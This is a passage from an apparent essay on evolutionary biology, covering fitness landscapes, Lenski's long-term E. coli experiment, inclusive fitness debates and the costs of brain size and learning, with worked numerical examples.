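The last step is the hardest, especially in species that reproduce sexually. In the earlier example, ab and AB are both peaks and AB is higher. When a few AB migrants join a group of ab, they mate mostly with ab partners, and many of their offspring inherit one new allele without the other, which puts them in the valley. Migrants from ab groups can also swamp the AB group before AB has spread. In 1997 Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli reviewed the evidence and found some support for the separate steps, but very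 few observations that the whole theory explained better than ordinary selection in large populations did. Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied that the critics had undervalued experiments on selection between groups. The theory could still be right about particular species, but nobody has shown that it accounts for much of adaptation.

### Other ways past a valley

Large populations can cross a valley without the whole population ever entering it. In stochastic tunnelling, a few individuals carry the harmful mutation at any time, and one of them acquires a second mutation that makes the pair useful. In the example, aB reduces fitness by 3%, Ab reduces it by 5%, and AB increases it by 10%. Suppose there are 100 million asexual bacteria and each mutation arises once in 100 million births. Each generation then produces about one new aB and one new Ab. Selection removes their descendants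 slowly, so the population contains on average about 1/0.03 = 33 aB individuals and 1/0.05 = 20 Ab individuals. One of these 53 becomes AB about every 1.9 million generations, and roughly one AB in five escapes early loss. The crossing therefore takes about ten million generations, or 10,000 years at 1,000 generations a year.

A deeper valley takes longer to cross, and one that requires three or more mutations together usually takes far longer. Sex can help a population climb by combining useful mutations, but once most individuals are on a peak, it tends to break up the rare combinations that could let the population leave that peak.

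Sometimes a population can follow a level path instead of crossing a valley, as in Gavrilets's holey landscapes. Biologists call such a connected set of equally fit genotypes a neutral network. For example, many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape, so a population can drift among them until it is close to a fitter one. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compares simulated evolution under the natural rules for how RNA letters pair and under nine invented sets of rules. On average, more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness under the natural rules and two of the invented sets, and fewer did under the others.

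But a population can also wander across level ground, where fitness stays the same, without reaching a peak. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations with "biomorphs", computer-drawn creatures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate selection. After a million steps, 32% of the simulated walks were still moving, while the other 68% had stopped at local peaks.

Extra dimensions can provide a way round a valley, as the third locus did in the earlier three-locus example. If a biologist tests only two alleles at a site where DNA allows four, some apparent peaks may have an uphill neighbour that the experiment left out. Small measured landscapes can therefore make populations seem more likely to get stuck than they are. Such detours made little difference in the DHFR landscape, however, because it already had many direct routes. In one set of simulations on Rough Mount Fuji landscapes,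 adding alleles increased the number of uphill routes to the highest peak but lowered the chance of reaching it.

The landscape can also change. A new drug concentration or temperature alters the fitness of many genotypes at once, so a population that was on a peak may now be on a slope. It can then climb to a peak it couldn't have reached before, although the genotype there might be less fit under the old conditions.

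### Peaks that are too far away

A population may fall short of the highest peak even when there are no other peaks to get stuck on. Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that on some landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, a greedy walk needs an enormous number of steps to reach the top. In one of his examples, with only 120 loci, a population taking one step every second would need longer than the time since the Big Bang.

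An uphill path can be much longer than 120 steps even though no genotype with 120 loci is more than 120 mutations away from any other. This is because sign epistasis can make a mutation useful, then harmful once another locus has changed, then useful again. The loci can behave like the digits of a binary counter, where the last digit flips at every step, the next flips half as often, and so on. A counter with 60 digits has about 10^18 settings, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. Fitness rises at every step, but the population mostly undoes and repeats changes it has already made.

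Kaznatcheev's proof shows that such landscapes are possible, and Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from it. Nobody knows whether these landscapes are common in organisms, or occur in them at all. The model also leaves out drift, sex and competition between mutants, any of which might let a population reach a peak sooner, and a natural environment would not stay the same for that long. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a population is at a peak just because selection has had plenty of time.

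The best direct evidence on whether populations reach the highest peak comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Each day, his team moved 1% of each population into fresh medium with a small amount of glucose, which allowed about 6.6 generations of growth. They froze samples every 500 generations and can thaw the ancestors to compete with their own descendants, an unusually direct way to measure fitness.

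After 50,000 generations, the average population grew about 70% faster than its ancestor in these competitions. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that the gains had slowed but had not stopped. They compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with one that keeps rising,

fitness = (1 + bt)^a

where t is the number of generations and a and b are constants. The second curve fitted better. When they fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the next 30,000 well, while the first curve predicted too little improvement. With round values that give a similar curve (a = 0.1 and b = 0.005), fitness is about 1.48 times the ancestor's after 10,000 generations, 1.74 times after 50,000 and 1.86 times after 100,000.

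These populations kept improving for decades, even in a laboratory environment that hardly changed. But this doesn't show that they were heading for the highest peak. Each could have been climbing a different one, and a curve with no upper limit can fit 50,000 generations of data even if there is a limit the populations haven't yet reached. The bacteria also changed one another's environment, for instance by releasing waste that others could eat, so they may have improved partly by adapting to each other.

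### The citrate mutants

Lenski's medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot consume when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the 12 populations used it. At about generation 31,500, one population evolved the ability, and it later grew several times larger. The other 11 populations also had citrate available but kept improving at using glucose.

The mutation that allowed citrate use could have been extremely rare, or it could have depended on earlier mutations. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by restarting evolution from frozen samples of the successful population. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, so some earlier mutation had probably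 made the change more likely by about generation 20,000.

Erik Quandt and colleagues identified one such mutation in 2015. It improved growth on acetate, a waste product, so it could spread regardless of any effect on citrate use. It later helped keep the first, weak citrate users from dying out. After further mutations had improved citrate use, the same mutation became harmful, an example of sign epistasis in a living population.

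In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich found that the new ability can evolve much faster. They selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 independent mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. Their result shows that the long wait depended on the conditions of Lenski's experiment, in which glucose was replenished daily and a weak ability to use citrate gave little advantage. It doesn't contradict the replay result, since the early and late samples in that experiment faced the same conditions. A population can fail to reach a much better way of living because the first step towards it isn't yet useful enough to spread.

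### The giraffe's nerve and the inverted retina

Popular arguments about local optima rely more on anatomy than on bacteria. The usual example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the voice box muscles. On the left side, its fibres run from the brain down the neck into the chest, loop under the aorta and return to the throat. In a giraffe this detour adds several metres. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct path behind one of the gill arteries. As necks lengthened and the heart moved away from the head, the artery pulled the nerve down with it.

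The nerve also has branches to the windpipe and gullet, which people sometimes give as a reason for the detour. But a separate short branch could serve those organs while another went straight to the voice box, as the *superior* laryngeal nerve already does. It is hard to believe that the detour is the best possible wiring for a giraffe.

Nobody has measured the fitness of the neighbouring genotypes, so we don't know that the recurrent laryngeal nerve is at a local optimum, although people usually assume it is. Mutations that shorten its route may be harmful because they disturb the arteries, which form together with the nerve in the embryo. In that case, a fitness valley lies between the current route and a shorter one. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the right-hand nerve runs directly to the voice box because the artery it normally loops around has developed in an unusual place.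 Most of these people have no symptoms, but the misplaced artery sometimes presses on the gullet. The long route could also persist without a valley, either because suitable mutations hardly ever arise or because a shorter nerve would bring so small an advantage that drift would determine whether it spread.

People also cite the nerve as evidence against a designer. It counts against a designer who planned each species separately and wanted short nerves, but not against one who worked through selection and accepted its results.

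The vertebrate retina is a weaker example. Its light-sensitive cells are at the back, so light has to pass through a layer of nerve cells to reach them, and the nerve fibres leave through a hole that creates a blind spot. An octopus's light-sensitive cells are at the front, and it has no blind spot. The eyes differ because a vertebrate's retina grows out of the developing brain, whereas an octopus's develops from a fold of skin.

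Defenders of our retina's arrangement point out that the light-sensitive cells use a lot of energy and constantly replace their worn-out parts, and that being at the back puts them next to a rich blood supply and a layer of cells that recycles their waste. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues found that long cells running through the retina act like optical fibres, guiding light past the other layers. Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson argued in 2022 that the arrangement also saves space in very small eyes, because the nerve cells can occupy the gap that has to be there anyway between the lens and the light-sensitive cells.

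These benefits don't all count equally. The light-guiding cells mostly reduce a problem that the arrangement itself causes. At the fovea, where human vision is sharpest, the nerve cells are pushed to the side, which suggests that they impair vision when they are in the way. The blood supply and the space saved are more convincing benefits, though octopuses see well without the vertebrate arrangement. The blind spot matters little to an animal whose other eye covers the gap. Nobody has weighed all the advantages and disadvantages for a whole animal, so we don't know which retina is better, or whether the answer is the same for a fish larva and a hawk.

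## When a global optimum exists and what selection maximises

Asking whether the octopus or the vertebrate has the better retina assumes a single scale for comparing them. Comparing whole organisms raises the same problem, so we should check that a best possible genotype exists before asking whether evolution has found it.

### What a global optimum needs

A global optimum is certain to exist if:

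- there is a fixed, finite set of options;
- a single scale ranks all of them; and
- the ranking doesn't change over time or with what other organisms are doing.

Some option must then come top, although several may tie. (An infinite set may have no top, just as there is no largest number.)

Calling an enzyme "the best possible" means very little without specifying which enzymes are being compared, because the best of one set can be mediocre in a larger one. The fittest of the 262,144 DHFR variants has the best combination of DNA letters at nine particular positions, but versions of the enzyme with changes elsewhere in the gene may be far better.

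The scale matters because most organs do several jobs. If one eye gives a sharper image and another works better at dusk, we can't say which is better until we know how much sharpness matters relative to night vision. Fitness lets us compare the two abilities, since both affect evolution only through reproduction. But their relative importance differs between an owl and a hawk, and it would change for the hawk if its prey became nocturnal. A ranking based on fitness is therefore harder to keep fixed.

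These conditions often don't hold in nature, but the landscapes in the last two sections mostly met them because the researchers chose the genotypes, held the environment steady and gave each genotype one number.

### Seascapes

Biologists call a fitness landscape that changes over time a fitness seascape. Peter and Rosemary Grant's study of finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major provides an example. A drought in 1977 left mostly large, hard seeds, and medium ground finches with deep beaks survived better than the rest. After exceptional rains in 1983, small seeds became plentiful and smaller-beaked birds did better. No beak was best in both periods, though there may have been a best one in each.

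We could average over the good and bad years, but there is more than one way to do that. Suppose wet and dry years alternate. One type of plant leaves 2 surviving offspring in a wet year and 0.4 in a dry one, while another always leaves 1. The variable plant averages 1.2 offspring a year, so it looks fitter. But its numbers change by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 every two years, so after 20 years only about 11% as many are left, while the steady plant's numbers are unchanged. We can still rank the two plants, but only after choosing a period and a way of averaging.

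### Lizards without a best strategy

The ranking can also change with what other organisms are doing, which biologists call frequency dependence. In 1996 Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a case in California's side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories. Blue-throated males hold smaller ones and guard their mates closely. Yellow-throated males hold no territory, but they look like females and sneak matings.

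Orange males beat blue ones by taking over their space and mates. Yellow males beat orange ones, which have too much territory to watch. Blue males beat yellow ones by guarding their mates. Each type could therefore spread when another was common, and the proportions of the three types rose and fell over the six years of the study.

These are invented fitnesses for a game of this kind:

| Common type | Fitness of orange | Fitness of blue | Fitness of yellow |
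|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Blue | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

We can say which type is fittest in any given population (or that they tie), but we can't say which is fittest overall. No scale could put orange above blue, blue above yellow and yellow above orange, because the first two rankings would put orange above yellow. If a type's fitness in a mixed population is the weighted average of the numbers in its column, mean fitness is exactly 1 in every mixture, so selection keeps changing the population without raising its mean fitness.

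### When the fittest type makes everyone worse off

Frequency dependence can cause trouble even when one type is always the fittest. Suppose that every organism starts with a fitness of 1. Cooperators give up 1 to produce benefits that the whole population shares, and defectors give up nothing. If p is the share of cooperators, the benefits add 3p to everybody's fitness, which gives

cooperators: 3p

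defectors: 1 + 3p

mean fitness: 1 + 2p

A defector is always fitter than a cooperator by 1, so defectors spread. But mean fitness depends on the number of cooperators, so it falls. If 1% of an asexual population are defectors at the start:

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.98 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.66 |
| 15 | 40% | 1.79 |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 1.00 |

In every population in this table, an individual does best by defecting, so selection favours defection and produces the worst possible population. Selection can therefore favour the fittest individuals without making the population fitter.

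Biologists who study cases like these usually look for an evolutionarily stable strategy instead of an optimum. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973. In symbols, if w(x, y) is the fitness of an individual playing x against a partner playing y, then x is stable if, for every alternative y, either

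w(x, x) > w(y, x)

or the two are equal and w(x, y) > w(y, y). Defection passes this test in the game above.

Sometimes the stable strategy is a mixture. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* describes a game in which two animals need food and at least one of them has to search for it. Suppose that an animal gets 3 if both search, 2 if only it searches, 5 if only its partner does and 1 if neither does. Searching is the better choice only when searchers are rare, and the population is stable when animals search a third of the time. At that point both choices yield an average of 2.33, less than the 3 they would all get if everyone searched. Fisher's argument about sons and daughters works in the same way, since the rarer sex is always the better one to produce.

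An evolutionarily stable strategy is therefore a best reply to itself. It need not be the best strategy in any other sense, and some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy. In the lizard game above, another type can invade whichever type is common.

### A best genotype that can't breed true

Sexual reproduction creates a different problem. One copy of the sickle-cell variant of a haemoglobin gene gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease, which is often fatal in childhood without treatment. Suppose that in a region with malaria, the fitnesses are 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two.

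The best genotype is the one with a single copy, but it can't take over. Two parents who each have one copy will, on average, have a quarter of their children with none, half with one and a quarter with two. If everyone in a population had the best genotype, the mean fitness of their children would be

¼ × 0.9 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.775

With random mating, the population instead settles where the sickle-cell variant makes up one-ninth of the copies of the gene:

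| Copies of the variant | Share of newborns | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.9 |
| One | 19.8% | 1 |
| Two | 1.2% | 0.2 |

The mean fitness is then about 0.91, the highest that any mixture of the two variants can reach under random mating. In this simple case, with one gene and constant fitnesses, selection therefore maximises mean fitness. The population is at the top of a hill on Wright's map of populations, even though four-fifths of its members are below the top on his map of genotypes.

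Even this maximum depends on which genetic variants are available. Suppose a mutation produced a chromosome carrying both versions of the gene, and everyone who inherited it had a fitness of 1, whatever else they inherited. The chromosome would spread by about 10% per generation while rare, and mean fitness would eventually rise to 1. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, theorists have shown that a population which no new variant can invade will have evolutionarily stable traits, at least in a broad class of models. Genetic obstacles may therefore matter less over very long periods. But the right mutation has to arise, and the environment has to stay the same until it does.

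### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher's fundamental theorem, from 1930, only appears to rule out much of this. As Gardner recounts, Fisher's clearest statement of the theorem equated the genetic variance in fitness with only the increase in mean fitness *ascribable to natural selection*. Because that variance can't be negative, natural selection's contribution can't be either, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that mean fitness will rise overall.

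The modern proof uses an equation that George Price published in 1970. If z is a trait and w is relative fitness, then

change in average z = cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

Here cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when fitter individuals tend to have more of it. Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Keep only the covariance, since that is the part of the change due to selection.
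2. Split an individual's fitness into g, the part we can predict by adding up the average effects of its genes, and e, everything else. By construction, g and e are uncorrelated.
3. Let the trait be g itself. The change due to selection is cov(g + e, g), which equals the variance of g.

The first step is the important one because it leaves out part of the change. Price argued in 1972 that Fisher had meant to do this, and the statistician A. W. F. Edwards defended the same reading in a 1994 review. Fisher called everything he left out "deterioration of the environment", which included changes in how other members of the population behave.

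The cooperation game shows how much this leaves out. Suppose half the population are cooperators with fitness 1.5 and half are defectors with fitness 2.5. The mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 0.25. The formula above uses relative fitness, so we divide the variance by the mean to get the answer in absolute fitness, which is 0.125.

| Stage | Mean fitness |
|---|---|
| Before selection | 2.000 |
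| Cooperators fall to 37.5%, with each type's fitness held constant | 2.125 |
| Each type's fitness falls by 0.375 because there are fewer cooperators | 1.750 |

The theorem correctly gives the rise of 0.125. Mean fitness still goes down overall, because the rise is followed by a larger fall that the theorem does not cover.

A population's mean fitness can also fall when no individual's fitness depends on others. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed that if two or more loci affect fitness, sexual reproduction can lower the mean even though every genotype's fitness stays constant. In the two-locus example from the section on landscapes, the fitnesses are 1.00 for ab, 0.95 for Ab, 0.97 for aB and 1.10 for AB. A population that is half ab and half AB has a mean fitness of 1.05. Selection raises the share of AB to 52.4%, which would bring the mean to 1.052. But if the survivors mate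 at random and their genes are freely shuffled, about a quarter of the offspring are Ab or aB, and the mean drops to 1.030. Moran called his paper "On the nonexistence of adaptive topographies" because Wright's surface of mean fitness doesn't, in general, predict which way a population will evolve.

Price was disappointed that the theorem proves so little. Gardner thinks the partial result is the valuable one, because it isolates the process that produces adaptations. He points out that we would correctly predict more defection if we expected individuals to maximise their own fitness, but would predict more cooperation if we expected the population to maximise its mean fitness. In his view, population geneticists thought they had refuted fitness maximisation in general, but had refuted only the idea that adaptation works "for the good of the species".

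I would claim only that, in this game, each individual's fitness predicts the direction of change, but not whether anyone's life gets better or worse.

### Hamilton's rule

Even an individual's own reproduction can be the wrong quantity when relatives interact. A worker bee has few or no offspring, yet genes for being a good worker spread because she helps relatives who carry copies of them. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours such help. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

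rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures genetic similarity compared with the population as a whole. It is normally 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for cousins and 0 for a random member of the population. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a relative can have three more, the benefit counts as 1.5 for a full sibling, which is worth the cost, but only 0.75 for a half-sibling, which isn't.

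The rule also implies that cooperation could spread in the earlier game if organisms interacted mainly with relatives. Cooperators gave up 1 unit of fitness to provide a benefit of 3, but the benefit went to cooperators and defectors alike, so r was 0. Among relatives, cooperators meet more cooperators than defectors do. A cooperator's fitness is then 3(r + (1 − r)p) and a defector's is 1 + 3(1 − r)p. The difference is 3r − 1, so cooperation spreads whenever r is more than 1/3. Among full siblings, selection would raise mean fitness from 1 to 3, the opposite of what happened before.

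Living near relatives doesn't guarantee this result, because relatives who stay together also compete for the same food and space. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) simulated populations in which individuals moved very little, and found that the extra competition could hinder cooperation even though neighbours were more closely related.

Hamilton turned his rule into a measure of an individual's success, inclusive fitness. It leaves out the offspring an individual has because of help from others, and adds the offspring that others have because of the individual's help, weighted by relatedness. Biologists can also count each individual's own offspring, including those it has because of others' help. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, show that in a simple model both methods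 give the same condition for altruism to spread. They prefer inclusive fitness because an animal can affect it through its own behaviour but can't choose how much help its neighbours give.

Their preference also has a practical basis. To test Hamilton's rule in the field, a biologist can watch who helps whom, count offspring and estimate relatedness. Helpers often do badly by a plain count of offspring, because the relatives they help may carry the gene for helping but not yet have had a chance to help. The biologist would need everyone's genotype to count those relatives as carriers.

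### Organisms as maximising agents

Hamilton expected organisms to behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Since the late 1990s, the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify this way of thinking mathematically. His formal Darwinism programme connects equations for gene frequencies with the mathematics of an agent choosing the best of several options. In an early version without social behaviour, every individual has the best available option if and only if selection has nothing to change and no available alternative would spread.

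Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen (2017), in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, extended the programme to populations whose environment and make-up fluctuate unpredictably. They start from reproductive value, the share of a distant future gene pool that will descend, on average, from an individual of a given age or condition. Fitness is then how much better an individual does than expected:

F = (W − v) / v

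Here v is the reproductive value of a typical individual of that kind, and W is what this individual passes on through its own survival and its share of its offspring. Suppose a ten-year-old animal has a 90% chance of surviving the year and has three offspring. Half of their genes come from it, so its share is 1.5 offspring. If an eleven-year-old has a reproductive value of 1 and a newborn 0.5, then W is 0.9 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.65. If a typical ten-year-old has a reproductive value of 1.5, this one has a fitness of 0.1, which means it does 10% better than expected.

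With this definition, the effect of selection depends only on the ordinary average of fitness over everything uncertain. But Crewe and colleagues gained this generality by leaving the genetics so unspecified that the model can't follow a population from one generation to the next. They also couldn't establish definite links to evolutionarily stable strategies. Results of this kind describe what selection does at a given moment and what an optimum would look like, but they don't show that a population will reach one.

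The most public attack on inclusive fitness came in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson questioned its value in *Nature*. Wilson had once been one of its main champions. One of the replies had 137 signatories, according to *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019), but Birch argues in *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) that the critics were right about an important point.

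Inclusive fitness assigns each offspring to the individual whose behaviour caused it, which works only if the effects of different individuals add up. Suppose two animals catch one rabbit each when they hunt alone but four between them when they hunt together. Neither animal caused the two extra rabbits by itself. Crediting both animals with both rabbits counts them twice, and crediting neither leaves them out. A similar problem arises when the benefit of help depends on the recipient's genes. A bird that gives alarm calls reveals its position to predators, so it may gain less from other birds' calls than a silent bird does.

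Birch thinks inclusive fitness can still work as an approximation when mutations have small effects. If a mutation makes a bird 1% more likely to call, the change in the bird's own risk is proportional to 0.01. Its extra calling also changes what it gains from a relative's extra calling, which complicates inclusive fitness, but this effect is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so we can usually ignore it.

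Whether this approximation is good enough depends on how adaptation happens. Fisher thought it happened mainly through tiny changes, and compared it to focusing a microscope. A very small random turn of the knob has about an even chance of improving the focus, but a large turn will probably overshoot. Motoo Kimura objected that drift eliminates most mutations with small benefits. H. Allen Orr later found that both were partly right, because the mutations that spread tend to be large when a population is far from an optimum and smaller as it gets close. The approximation should therefore be most reliable near the optimum. Levin and Grafen think the animals that biologists study are usually near it, which is a reasonable guess for many traits.

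Birch also proposes a more limited use for inclusive fitness, as a standard for what counts as an improvement. If selection first makes an animal better at feeding itself, then makes it share food with its siblings, and then reduces the number of offspring it loses by sharing, the animal's own number of offspring falls in the middle stage, but its inclusive fitness rises throughout. Biologists can therefore call all three changes improvements by the same standard, without assuming that selection usually produces improvement, let alone the best behaviour available. Birch doubts that it does so reliably.

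### The dispute over "folk" inclusive fitness

Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, raised a different objection to Hamilton's measure. Many biologists explain inclusive fitness to students as an individual's own offspring plus its effects on relatives, but forget to subtract the offspring that came from others' help. Theorists regard this "folk" definition as a mistake, but Fromhage and Jennions defended it. Jennions argued in *Organisms aim to maximize inclusive fitness in order to pass genes* (2019) that subtracting those offspring makes no sense for a queen bee, whose body and behaviour evolved to depend on her workers.

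They support this with the example of a species that breeds in pairs, in which one partner can have two offspring only if the other helps. The first partner chooses a role, and the second takes the other. If we remove every offspring that depended on help, the breeder scores 0 and the helper scores 2r. Everyone should then want to be the helper, which is absurd.

Wild and West agree that it is absurd, but they deny that inclusive fitness implies it. In their view, Hamilton's method removes only the effects of neighbours who behave *differently from the population average*, and keeps the ordinary social conditions that everybody faces. By helping, the first partner then loses two of its own offspring and gains two of its partner's, weighted by r. The net effect is −2 + 2r, which is negative unless the partners are genetically identical, so the first partner should choose to breed.

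Fromhage, Jennions and two colleagues argued in 2024 that a termite queen who can't breed without workers would have an inclusive fitness of zero. Wild and West reply, as before, by asking what would happen if a queen and a worker swapped roles. If the queen has f offspring, she would lose f and gain rf, while the worker would gain f and lose rf. So it is better to be the queen, as common sense suggests.

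A model of offspring leaving home shows why the ordinary social conditions have to stay in the calculation. Suppose half of all offspring leave, a fifth of those die on the way, and the survivors compete for places elsewhere. An individual that leaves risks its life but frees a place that its relatives can compete for. By Wild and West's formula, selection favours a slightly greater tendency to leave if relatedness within the group is above 0.36. Without the competition at home, leaving would help nobody, and the model would make no sense.

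They reject the folk definition because it counts some offspring twice. Suppose full siblings help one another, and each gives up 1 offspring to produce 1.5 extra offspring among its siblings. Hamilton's rule gives ½ × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, so selection opposes helping. But a helper's siblings often carry the same gene and help it in return, which gives it 0.75 extra offspring on average. The folk definition adds these to the 0.75 credited to the helper for helping its siblings, giving 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and wrongly predicts that helping will spread.

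Fromhage and Jennions knew about this problem. They argued that it would be negligible for genes that only rarely affect behaviour, and proposed correcting for it by comparing an individual's score with the score it would have had if it alone hadn't helped. The 0.75 it receives from its siblings is the same either way, so it cancels out and leaves −0.25. Wild and West reply that the problem remains even when the genes rarely affect behaviour, because rarity reduces the cost of helping and the double-counted benefit in the same proportion. They add that the correction only reproduces Hamilton's answer.

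Wild and West are right about the arithmetic but less convincing when they treat the original objection as a simple misunderstanding. Hamilton's definition does remove "all components" due to the social environment, and Birch, who is sympathetic to inclusive fitness, says that it credits a queen's larvae to the workers who rear them. Biologists who build models may have been applying a more sensible rule than Hamilton's definition. If so, Fromhage and Jennions found a real fault in the definition, but their replacement needs a correction that the version of inclusive fitness used by those biologists doesn't.

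The most useful part of the exchange for the wider question is Wild and West's pair of conditions for a quantity that selection could make organisms appear to maximise:

- each organism has full control over the quantity; and
- natural selection favours genes that increase it.

Folk inclusive fitness fails both criteria, because it includes offspring that result from other individuals' unusual behaviour and selection can act against increasing it. A population's mean fitness also fails both, as the cooperation game illustrates. Inclusive fitness meets both if the effects of different individuals add together, or if mutations are small enough for this to be approximately true. Wild and West accept that their analysis relies on such assumptions, and argue that analyses using the folk measure have too.

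### What "as if maximising" does and doesn't imply

When these conditions hold, a biologist can ask which available behaviour would give an animal the highest inclusive fitness, and expect selection to move behaviour towards it. Levin and Grafen acknowledge that this is a working assumption, because biologists rarely have the genetic information needed to test whether an animal has reached the maximum.

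People disagree about whether the assumption also shows what organisms are actually aiming at. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, distinguishes biologists who think talk of purpose in nature is strictly false, those who treat it as a useful fiction, and those who think organisms actually have reproductive success as their goal. He puts Ernst Mayr in the first group and Grafen in the third. Mayr's example was a warbler that left his New Hampshire home for the south on the night of 25 August. He held that it left because of its physiology and because its ancestors had reproduced successfully by migrating, and that it needed no goal. Woodford rejects the view that reproduction is an organism's ultimate aim.

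The mathematics can't settle this, because nothing in Hamilton's rule requires a warbler to represent its number of descendants or its relatedness to other warblers. (Whether humans pursue fitness is a question for the next section but one.)

We can see the difference between maximising fitness and following a rule that used to increase it when conditions change. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally the sea. There, we could predict their path equally well by assuming that they were maximising fitness or heading for the light. On a beach with hotels behind it, many crawl inland towards the lamps and die.

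## Whether intelligence and agency were goals of evolution

A hatchling turtle that could work out where the sea was, instead of crawling towards the brightest light, would survive on a beach with hotels. Cases like this make intelligence look like something any animal would be better off with, and from there it is easy to think that evolution was heading towards it. This runs together three claims:

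- evolution aimed at intelligence;
- intelligence was likely to arise;
- selection favours intelligence wherever it can arise.

Evidence that intelligence was likely to evolve, or that selection usually favours it, is not evidence that evolution aimed at it. Rivers that run over soft rock for long enough are likely to carve valleys, but they don't aim to. Image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times, and the argument against intention applies to each case, because an outcome is intended only if something represented it beforehand.

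### What a brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that this share peaks at about two-thirds in children of around five. An animal with a larger brain has to take in more energy or use less elsewhere, so selection favours the larger brain only if its benefits outweigh that disadvantage.

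Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues tested this by breeding guppies for brain size. They began with three stocks of 75 breeding pairs, descended from wild fish in Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the guppy, so they let each pair breed first, then used the parents' brains to decide which offspring to keep. Within each stock they bred one line for large brains relative to body size and another for small ones.

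After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains about 9% bigger. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell two symbols from four to get food. But large-brained fish had smaller guts (by 20% in males and 8% in females) and produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed whether this showed that larger brains meant better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Later tests gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, brain size made no difference to how 96 females approached a task in which the correct answer kept switching.

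The value of a larger brain also depended on where the fish lived. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived 13.5% better than small-brained ones when predators were present, but large-brained males had no survival advantage. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) found that large-brained fish of both sexes lived 22% shorter lives in safe conditions. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to develop the idea that animals offset the energy demands of larger brains with smaller guts, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other species.

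In a separate test, Mery and Kawecki (2002, *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*) selected fruit flies for learning itself. They let 150 flies from each of eight populations lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one flavour contained quinine, a bitter substance the flies already avoided. The researchers then replaced both jellies with clean ones. Three hours later they began collecting eggs, and they bred the next generation only from those laid on the flavour that had never been bitter. They switched the bitter flavour every generation, so an inborn preference for one flavour would not have helped for long. Eight control populations never encountered quinine.

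At first, the early taste of quinine had no effect on where the flies laid their eggs later. From about generation 15, flies in the selected populations consistently avoided the flavour that had contained quinine. They also did better than the control flies when tested with apple and tomato, so their improvement was not limited to orange and pineapple.

This ability came with disadvantages. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) found that larvae from the selected populations competed less well for scarce food. *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) compared flies that repeatedly had to learn with genetically similar flies that didn't, and argued that using the ability can also put flies at a disadvantage. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies selected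 for learning lived about 15% shorter lives, while flies selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young.

The disadvantage isn't always so large. In *What are the costs of learning?*, parasitic wasps selected for fast learning lived as long and laid as many eggs as unselected wasps. The only sign of a disadvantage was that their learning gradually declined towards its old level once selection stopped.

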